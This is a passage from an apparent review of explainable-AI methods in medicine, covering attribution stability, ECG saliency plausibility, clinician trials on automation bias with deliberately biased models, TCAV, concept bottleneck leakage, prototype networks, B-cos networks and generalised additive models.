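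Some medical papers now include this warning. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high attribution score for embryo quality doesn't mean that changing it would change the chance of a birth. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, ask researchers to discuss whether their explanations capture causes. They also distinguish important features from useful ones. For example, a long hospital stay predicts deterioration, but a doctor can't act on it.

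### When the record describes the care

Hospital records show what staff did as well as the patient's condition. In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) trained a neural network on every chart entry, laboratory result and fluid measurement from more than 21,000 intensive-care patients. From 48 hours of data, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.85. The events most indicative of death included resuscitation instructions, the assignment of consent to a next of kin, and a visit by a priest.

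These events show that staff or family already expected the patient to die. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) warn in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that if religious visiting patterns changed, the model could misjudge patients' chances and lead staff to act too slowly or unnecessarily. The model may also be least useful when it is most confident, because a prediction that relies on the priest's visit repeats what staff already know.

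The ranking came from weights that the network learned for combining the events of each hour, not from SHAP. Like attention weights, they don't prove influence, and the team didn't report whether deleting the priest's visit changed the predictions. Some of the rankings also made little sense. For one patient, in an hour with only six readings, the model prioritized a note that he had no known allergies. Deasy and colleagues suggest that a clinician could ignore events like the priest's visit and consider the next most important ones. But ignoring an event in the explanation doesn't remove its effect on the predicted risk. Removing that effect requires deleting the event and running the model again, or training a new model without it.

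Lundberg and colleagues used attributions more directly to find faults in hospital data. Their model predicted how long an operation would take, and they explained its error instead of its prediction to see which variables made the model worse. When they swapped the labels of two operating rooms as a test, the overall error looked normal, but the score for one of the rooms changed clearly. They also found two real problems that nobody had noticed. A temporary fault in the record system had affected some operations under general anaesthesia, and changes in technology and staffing had made the atrial fibrillation variable misleading. This monitoring works only once the true outcomes are known.

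### How stable are the scores?

Two models can have different explanations even without sampling noise. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examines the members of an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham Heart Study. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure had the two highest SHAP rankings in one member but were at the bottom in some others, perhaps because different variables carried the same information.

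*NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical explanation system, reports much better stability. Over 30 runs, resampled SHAP scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones, where 1 means they are proportional. However, this measure depends mostly on the largest scores. If three variables score 10, 1 and -1 in one run and 10, -1 and 1 in the next, the cosine similarity is also 0.96, although two scores have changed sign.

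*Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) finds similar feature rankings across several prediction tasks, though the rankings are less stable in comparisons of early stages of the disease. The paper acknowledges that this consistency may reflect how clinics collect data rather than what matters clinically.

Brankovic and colleagues recommend recomputing explanations on resampled data, or on models trained with different seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. They add that two models may emphasise different vital signs and still point to the same problem. If one ranks respiratory rate first and the other oxygen flow, both suggest trouble with breathing. Summing the scores of related variables before comparing models would show this agreement.

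### Heartbeats and signal size

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through several leads, each showing it from a different angle. A ten-second recording with 12 leads and 500 values per second has 60,000 values to score. Each heartbeat appears as a small P wave, then the tall QRS complex with its R peak, the nearly flat ST segment and the rounded T wave. For many conditions, guidelines state which of these parts doctors should examine, so researchers can compare a map with the guidelines.

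Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, did this for 13 gradient-based methods and four networks, each trained to detect one condition. They aligned the heartbeats by their R peaks, combined the maps of correctly detected cases, and measured what share of the positive attribution fell in the part of the heartbeat named in the guidelines. The table below shows five rows of their results.

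| Method | Atrioventricular block (PR interval) | Ischaemia (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% |
| Plain gradient | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Random scores | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |

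Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random scores on at least one condition. LRP-ε looked excellent on the bundle branch blocks, where the relevant part of the signal is also the tallest, but almost completely missed the ST segment. For Integrated Gradients, the size of the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the size of the signal. The three SIGN variants, which use only the sign of the input and not its size, beat random scores on every condition.

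A small linear model shows where the difference comes from. Suppose its weight is 0.5 at the R peak, where a patient's signal measures 1.5 millivolts, and 2 in the ST segment, where the signal measures 0.2 millivolts.

| Method | R peak | ST segment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, or Integrated Gradients from a flat line | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Gradient times sign of input | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients from a healthy heartbeat with the same R peak and an ST segment at 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

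Gumpfer and colleagues argue that the ST segment can't receive both 4.6% and 63.8% of one network's attribution. In this example, though, all three rows correctly describe the same model. They differ in what they compare the patient with. A flat line is a poor comparison because the difference between a heartbeat and no heartbeat doesn't help diagnose ischaemia. A healthy heartbeat seems to fit the doctor's question better, provided its peaks line up with the patient's.

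The study measures plausibility, not faithfulness, as the paper states. It also used a single network architecture and credited attributions to the right part of the heartbeat even in an uninformative lead. Testing whether the ischaemia network uses the ST segment would require flattening that segment and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Choosing the window and the replacement

Anyone masking a signal must choose how much time and how many channels to replace at once. As in speech, masking a small piece may not change the model's output, because the rest of the signal carries the same information. Masking the whole ST segment in every lead of an ECG avoids this problem, but the result can't show which lead mattered.

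In sleep recordings, models usually assign a sleep stage to each 30-second window. *From Sleep Staging to Spindle Detection* (2025) associates sleep spindles, which are short bursts of brain activity, mainly with the stage called N2 and describes them as implausible during waking or REM sleep. This suggests a possible check, since a map for N2 that never marked spindles would be suspect. But a one-second spindle fills only a thirtieth of the window, so a single score for the whole window would not pick it out. Methods that multiply by the input give almost no attribution to a quiet channel, so they understate the importance of low muscle tone, a sign of REM sleep, as they do with the ST segment.

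The values that replace masked data can themselves look like a clinical finding. For example, a stretch of zeros in an ECG resembles a pause in the heartbeat. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) warns that if a classifier has learned to associate zeros with one class, a masking test may work differently for each predicted class. In monitoring data, a gap may also be informative, because whether staff take a measurement can depend on how ill the patient seems. Deasy and colleagues therefore entered missing readings as events of their own. Deleting a reading from such a record removes the evidence it held but adds a missing reading, which is also evidence.

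*EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for models of brain recordings, accounts for such effects by subtracting the result of masking in random order. Faithfulness scores can still reflect the model more than the explanation. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares two ECG models, one using colour images of the signal and the other monochrome images, on data from people with epilepsy. For the colour model, guided backpropagation had a median faithfulness of 0.698 on heartbeats the model correctly flagged as at risk and -0.092 on at-risk heartbeats it missed. Across methods, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the predicted probability.

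The colour model flagged 85 of 125 at-risk heartbeats and the monochrome model flagged 23, so the colour model's explanations looked more faithful on average. On the 20 heartbeats that both models got right, the colour model's explanations were still better localised and more stable for six of the seven methods, but their advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and for three methods it reversed.

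## Do explanations help people judge a model's advice?

Most of the tests so far compare an explanation with the model or with an expert's outline. A hospital also needs to know what happens when a doctor sees the explanation next to the model's advice. Researchers measure several outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence about the others:

- Decisions: are diagnoses or doses better with the explanation than with the advice alone?
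- Noticing wrong advice: do people reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice?
- Prediction: can people tell what the model will answer, or where it will fail?
- Trust: do people feel that they can rely on the model?

Better decisions matter most to patients, but how much an explanation improves them depends on how often the model is right. Suppose doctors choose between two diagnoses and follow a model's advice 70% of the time, whether or not it is right. A persuasive explanation raises this to 80% for both right and wrong advice. An explanation that helps doctors tell right advice from wrong raises it to 75% when the advice is right and lowers it to 50% when it is wrong.

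| Correct decisions | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right in 80% of cases | 62% | 68% | 70% |
| Model right in 40% of cases | 46% | 44% | 60% |

Both explanations seem to help with the better model, but the persuasive one does harm with the worse model. A study therefore has to include wrong advice to tell the two explanations apart. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but acknowledges that its participants saw only correct advice. In such a study, anything that makes people agree more with the model will improve their accuracy.

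### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of good and bad AI advice with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

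Participants diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with a model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The scores came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a biased model for the other three. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to see Grad-CAM maps as well, while the other 231 saw only the scores.

According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registration, each model was biased for one disease and gave standard scores for the other two. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high score for heart failure to patients with a body mass index of at least 30. A third always gave a high score for COPD when the team had applied a filter to the radiograph.

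According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the "pneumonia" model was actually trained to predict age, and its map marked the bones instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice this and disregard the model.

Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

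| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, scores and maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | -11.3 | -15.5 to -7.2 |
| Biased model, scores and maps | -9.1 | -13.2 to -4.9 |

With the biased models, participants who saw maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the interval runs from -2.7 to 7.2, so the trial can't exclude a moderate benefit. Accuracy still clearly remained below the baseline. The 4.4-point gain with the standard model isn't an effect of the maps alone, because the scores by themselves gave a gain of 2.9 points. The intervals for those two gains overlap widely.

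The result fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Khera and colleagues warn that time pressure in clinics probably makes the resulting errors worse. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that a model could be systematically biased. According to Healthcare Dive, Jabbour and colleagues suggest more training, or explanations in words instead of pictures.

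Words might help because the map left the participants a lot to work out. It showed bright bones, and they had to infer that the model was estimating age and that its pneumonia score was worthless. When Chapagai and colleagues used software to look for errors, false alarms and correct findings had similar maps. The researchers had put an obvious clue in the participants' map, and it still made little difference, so subtler faults would probably be harder to notice.

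The trial mainly tested false alarms. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of people without a disease whom the participants correctly cleared. Testing missed diseases would need a different display, because this one showed a map only for scores above 50, so participants would have had no map to inspect if the model missed pneumonia. The team also notes that a web survey differs from clinical work, and that other clinicians might understand the maps better than these participants.

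### When the advice is wrong

Explanations can also make people follow wrong advice more often. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), participants decided on referrals with help from models that were right 80% of the time. They agreed with wrong advice 77% of the time when they saw no explanation and 92% of the time when they saw scores for the importance of each feature. Agreement with all advice rose from 72% to 78%, so if a fifth of the advice was wrong, agreement with right advice rose only from about 71% to 75%. The explanations seem to have made the advice more persuasive without helping participants tell right advice from wrong, and the quality of decisions did not differ significantly between the groups that had AI support.

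In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a weak model, which was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in radiographs of the arm and hand. Each participant gave an opinion, then saw a Grad-CAM map, and later saw the model's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback improved accuracy, except when the model was wrong or when students read radiographs that showed an abnormality.

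A saliency map may not reveal a model's error because it shows where the model found evidence but not what that evidence was. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues asked 36 radiologists to describe the highlighted regions in 20 lung scans (*Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, 2022). They marked 41 separate areas but agreed on a basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five.

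The model had misclassified three of the benign scans as malignant. The radiologists used terms that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often for the highlighted areas in these scans than for the other benign areas. The maps therefore gave them little reason to overrule the model. However, there were only three such scans, and they may have looked malignant to both people and the model. In that case, even a perfectly faithful map would have highlighted something the radiologists also found suspicious.

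### Studies with more favourable results

Some studies find that explanations improve decisions, including two summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025). In one, a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), radiologists who saw local explanations, based on features of the image in front of them, were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw global explanations based on prototypes. They were largely unaware of being more receptive. This comparison shows that the format of an explanation matters, but not that either format is better than advice alone. Being more receptive is also a risk when the advice is wrong.

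In the other study, Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and had no significant benefit for experienced ones. Less experienced clinicians have more to gain from good advice, but they may also be less able to recognise a bad explanation.

In their own experiment, Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. Each worked through about twelve hours of signals. They marked arousals without AI, with a "black-box" model that gave only its predictions, and with a "white-box" version that also showed explanations. The AI's assistance was sometimes available from the start and sometimes came afterwards, as a check on the participant's own marks.

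White-box assistance used as a check improved median performance at finding arousals by about 30% over black-box assistance. But it took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight participants said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

This gain can't be attributed to saliency maps alone. The white-box version used DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing the network's internal responses with those for a reference input, but it also displayed the model's confidence and decision threshold. Knowing that a prediction barely passed the threshold may be more useful than knowing which channel contributed to it. Kraft and colleagues also measured performance against the clinical standard they had used to train the model, so imitating the model would tend to raise a participant's score.

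They also cite a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which explanations helped only when the AI outperformed people working alone. One would expect this result if explanations help mainly by making people agree with the AI.

### False explanations for insulin doses

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested whether the content of an explanation matters. Eight clinicians recommended insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, and the team compared these with three specialists' doses. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw a model's dose in the second, and saw the dose with an explanation in the third, with at least a week between rounds.

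| Assistance | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Model's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Model's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from no assistance to full assistance was statistically significant, but the additional improvement from the explanation was not. Everyone saw the same patients and went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The four junior clinicians improved most. The senior clinicians became more confident although their accuracy hardly changed.

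In ten cases, the team kept the model's dose but shuffled the explanation's scores among the variables without telling the clinicians. The explanations then helped less and sometimes did harm, especially among junior clinicians, so clinicians evidently read them and reacted to them. But the team measured benefit with a combination of accuracy and confidence, so we can't tell how much worse the doses themselves became. The test also doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors, which would require giving them true explanations for wrong doses.

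A deeper problem is that the "correct" explanations were constrained to agree with medical knowledge. He and colleagues applied this constraint to the results of a method related to Shapley values that also scores pairs of variables. For one patient, staff had cut the insulin before lunch from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation scored this combination as lowering the predicted dose. The team considered this wrong, and the constrained version scored it as raising the dose.

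The constraint changed the explanation but not the network. If the network did lower the dose in response to this combination, the original explanation was faithful and the correction hid a fault. The explanations became more plausible to specialists, whose agreement with the ten highest-ranked items rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, but a clinician who uses them to check the model's reasoning may be checking the specialists' reasoning instead.

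### Predicting a model and trusting it

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) tested this with radiologists and a model that detects collapsed lungs. The radiologists saw explanations and rated how likely the model was to report a collapsed lung. The analysis had to separate this rating from their own diagnosis, since a radiologist who assumes the model is right can often predict its answer from their diagnosis alone.

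Even when radiologists thought a collapsed lung was very unlikely, they gave ratings about 12.5 points higher if the model had reported one. The paper concludes that the explanations worked, but the 95% credible interval for the 12.5-point difference is -2.4 to 27.2, so the evidence is weak for the cases that matter most, where the radiologist and the model disagree.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared people's predictions with their trust and with mathematical tests. The researchers randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to see maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps, estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly, and predicted whether it would be right on six more photographs.

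| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the network (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Mathematical tests won, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly. Grad-CAM led to the best estimates of accuracy, while guided backpropagation scored best on most of the mathematical tests. A developer's choice of method could depend on which result they looked at.

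Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how the maps were displayed. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. All participants also saw the original photographs, though. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show that even Grad-CAM helped. The network, ResNet50, is right on about three quarters of ImageNet photographs. If the test photographs were typical, a participant who ignored the maps and always predicted that the network was right would have been wrong only about 25% of the time, far less often than the participants who used the maps.

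Guided backpropagation's maps of photographs hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones, so it is hard to accept Kares and colleagues' suggestion that the method may suit audits where faithfulness matters most. They also looked for mathematical scores that could replace user studies. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates of accuracy for two of the methods, as was better localisation, but for Grad-CAM and LIME more stable maps were associated with worse estimates. They made 21 comparisons using only 12 classes, so peculiarities of a few classes could explain some of the results.

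In an earlier study, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) examined whether maps help people predict a classifier's answers. According to Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped with only one of three classifiers. Faithfulness scores didn't indicate how useful a map would be to people. Neither did localisation scores, unlike in the later study. Both studies give developers reason to test a map with users on the intended task.

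Trust is easier to measure, but it is not clear that more trust is better. Kares and colleagues cite a review in which only about half the studies found that explanations increased trust, compared with no explanation or a random one. In Rainey and colleagues' study, trust fell as participants used the model. Nobody had told them the right diagnoses, so they must have judged the model by its output. The model was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, so it was sensible to trust it less. Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. According to Kraft and colleagues, clinicians sometimes say they doubt an AI's advice but follow it anyway.

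### The argument over clinical use

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations can't assure a doctor that an individual decision is right, and that doctors should rely on careful validation of the model instead. Even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows only what influenced a prediction, which may give the doctor no reason to believe the prediction.

Jabbour and colleagues' trial supports this argument. Its participants had a map for each false alarm and mostly failed to use it, whereas a simple validation on people aged 80 or over would have shown that the model never ruled out pneumonia in that group. An average over all ages might have hidden this fault, so validation has to test the right subgroups separately.

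But validation can't guarantee that an individual decision is right either. If a model is right for 80% of patients, a doctor still doesn't know whether the next patient is among the other 20%. A model could instead withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and the same three diseases. Withholding some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, so clinicians missed more cases of disease. A hospital would have to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth more missed diagnoses.

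*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgement. The paper claims that post-hoc explanations can make clinicians more accurate and help them predict a model's behaviour and justify decisions.

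The best evidence that explanations improve accuracy is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw saliency maps than when they saw only the AI's output. Experts with explanations were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This shows that Jabbour and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every task.

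A difference between the tasks could explain the results. A radiologist can judge whether a marked spot contains a lesion by looking at it. The cause of respiratory failure also depends on the history and laboratory results, so looking at the marked area of the radiograph isn't enough to identify it. If maps help by directing a reader's eyes, they may not need to be faithful, as Hatherley and colleagues contend. But then a network trained to locate lesions might work better, as it did in Arun and colleagues' comparison.

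The evidence that explanations help people predict a model's behavior is weaker, at least for saliency maps. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. But participants in Kares and colleagues' study were wrong about more than a third of the photographs, and the study of collapsed lungs was inconclusive about cases where the radiologist disagreed with the model.

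A plausible explanation can help a doctor justify a wrong decision as well as a right one. Hatherley and colleagues propose combining explanations with information about who designed a system, how reliable it is and where it fails. Their proposal is close to Ghassemi and colleagues' position because much of that information comes from validation.

Hatherley and colleagues also ask why post-hoc explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones, which can be biased and encourage overconfidence too. But a hospital that already has a model is deciding whether to add a map to the model's advice, rather than choosing between a map and a colleague's explanation. The map is worth adding only if clinicians make better decisions with it.

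To reduce automation bias, they suggest making users wait 30 seconds or give their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. These measures might work just as well without an explanation. Participants in Rainey and colleagues' study gave their own opinion first, but the feedback still didn't help them when the model was wrong. A fair test of the defence would ask every clinician for an initial judgement, randomly assign half of them to see maps, and include enough wrong advice to show whether the maps help people reject it.

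## Do concepts, prototypes and counterfactuals explain better than heat maps?

A heat map for an image of a blue jay may be brightest on the wing. The network could have used the wing's colour, pattern or shape, and the map would look the same in each case. Fel concludes that attributions show where a model finds its evidence but not which features it uses there. This ambiguity also affects experts. In the study by Gandomkar and colleagues, radiologists seldom agreed on what a map had highlighted in a lung scan.

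Other explanations are meant to name or show the property that affected the model's output. Some work on a model that is already trained, while others require developers to train a new kind of model.

### Testing a finished model for a named property

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduce TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a user takes these steps:

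1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations (the numbers its units output) at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra picture x, compute how the class score h changes when the activations f(x) move slightly in that direction: S = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
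5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.
6. Repeat with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept if the scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

The result describes a whole class instead of one picture, and the user can test any property for which examples exist. Kim and colleagues applied the method to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often graded such eyes as 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023) applies the same method to recordings of brain activity.

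Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with heat maps. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty online workers saw heat maps made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad and rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. However, the researchers didn't ask the workers to interpret TCAV scores. They had also chosen the two concepts for TCAV to test, and finding the right concepts is much of the work when the shortcut is unknown.

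TCAV counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises every zebra's score by a tiny amount gets a 1. The direction v can also be wrong. Suppose one unit's activation, a1, is stripes plus noise, and another's, a2, is the noise alone. The best classifier for stripes is a1 - a2, so v points along (1, -1), but adding stripes to a picture changes only a1. If the class score is a1 + 2a2, adding stripes raises it by 1, but moving along (1, -1) lowers it by 1. TCAV then gives stripes a 0, even though adding them always raises the class score. The second unit is a suppressor, like the ones that complicate attributions. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that the commonly used vectors can produce arbitrary TCAV scores, and it recommends estimating how the activations change with the concept instead.

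*Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's vector may be inconsistent between layers, depend on where the concept appears in the image, or mix several concepts. For example, when Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. The scores also depend on which random pictures are used, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes averaging them over several random sets.

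Users are also limited to testing the concepts they think of. Fel's method, CRAFT, extracts concepts from the network automatically and then estimates the importance of each. His analysis shows that estimating importance implicitly uses attribution methods, so problems such as saturation can return, affecting concepts instead of pixels.

### Predicting through named properties

A concept bottleneck model has to predict named properties first and then compute its answer from them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one such model uses a knee X-ray to estimate ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and grades the severity of osteoarthritis from those estimates. The paper reports accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and get a new grade, which a heat map doesn't allow.

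The main weakness is leakage, where the value for a concept carries information about something else. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) studies leakage with a label that is 1 if either of two concepts is present. These invented values show how it can arise.

| First concept | Second concept | Label | Model's value for the first concept |
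|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | 1 | 0.4 |
| Present | Absent | 1 | 0.9 |
| Present | Present | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model is always right about the first concept. But applying a cut-off of 0.25 to the same number gives the label, because a value of 0.4 also means that the second concept is present. If the model's last step uses this lower cut-off and a doctor corrects 0.4 to 0, the label wrongly changes to 0.

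Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade, and a clinician who corrects the grade would unknowingly alter that information too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) shows a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male". Leakage like this doesn't lower accuracy, so the usual tests miss it.

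One remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with concepts designed to be uninformative about the label. A model that passed on probabilities still classified accurately, which proves leakage. With yes-or-no values, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible if the last step is also trained on the true concept values instead of the predicted ones. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take. Both can be right, because a last step trained on predicted values could learn to exploit the pattern of errors across many yes-or-no answers, whereas training on true values doesn't expose it to those errors.

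*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that a strict bottleneck reduces accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs therefore let other information from the image bypass the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on two leakage scores. The design with almost no leakage predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that the concepts explain the prediction.

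### Comparing parts with training examples

Prototype networks explain a prediction with pictures instead of names. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, which learns typical parts of each class from image labels alone. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how ProtoPNet classifies an image. The network computes a grid of features for the image and measures the distance from each position in the grid to each prototype, which is a list of numbers. It turns each prototype's smallest distance into a similarity score, then adds up the weighted scores for each class. To show what a prototype stands for, it displays the closest patch from the training images.

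A bird might score 4 for its resemblance to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 2.5 for its wing bars. If both weights are 1, these two parts add 6.5 to the score for that species. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the explanation that the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those in the prototypes. The model uses these comparisons to make its prediction, so the explanation isn't post-hoc.

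But "looks like" can refer to colour, texture or shape, and heat maps are ambiguous in the same way. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* addresses this by changing properties such as hue and texture in the image and measuring how much the similarity falls. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several training patches for each prototype so readers can see what the patches share, such as a particular shade of blue.

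The network may also measure similarity differently from how people judge it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that image compression that people barely notice can change which prototypes an image matches. As with Grad-CAM, each match may depend on pixels outside the patch shown to the reader.

### Exact contributions and readable curves

B-cos networks keep the heat map but make it an exact summary of the calculation. Parisini and colleagues list them with prototype networks as models that offer "a degree of interpretability". Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, who introduced them in 2022, replaced the usual weighted sum in each unit with

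output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B - 1)

Here w is a weight vector of length 1, cos(x, w) measures how well the input x aligns with w, and B is a setting greater than 1. The output is large only if the input resembles the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the data. For any input, each unit still computes a weighted sum, so the whole network also computes a single weighted sum, and the class score is exactly the sum of one contribution per input value. The networks also receive the inverse of each colour value so that dark pixels can contribute.

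Like other attributions that add up to the score, an exact summary of how the score arose can still mislead someone who uses it to predict the effect of a change. Take w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (5, 0) and B = 2. The cosine between w and x is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The effective weights are 0.36 and 0.48, so the map shows contributions of 1.8 and 0. But slightly raising the second input raises the output at a rate of 0.96, twice its effective weight, because the cosine also rises.

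For tables, generalised additive models are easier to read. They compute

log odds = b + f_1(age) + f_2(blood pressure) + ...

Each f is a curve that a doctor can inspect, and some versions add terms for pairs of variables. Caruana and colleagues (2015) built such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have put patients with asthma in danger.

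SHAP scores might also have revealed the asthma effect, but the additive model lets the doctor correct it too. If the asthma term is -0.7, it halves the odds of death for every patient with asthma, and setting it to 0 removes only that effect. Retraining without the asthma variable might not remove it, since the effect could move to a correlated variable, such as inhaler use. Someone still has to recognise that a curve makes no medical sense. The approach also doesn't work on raw images. A pixel in the top left corner may show skin in one photograph and hair in the next, so a curve for that pixel would be meaningless.

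### Images altered to change the prediction

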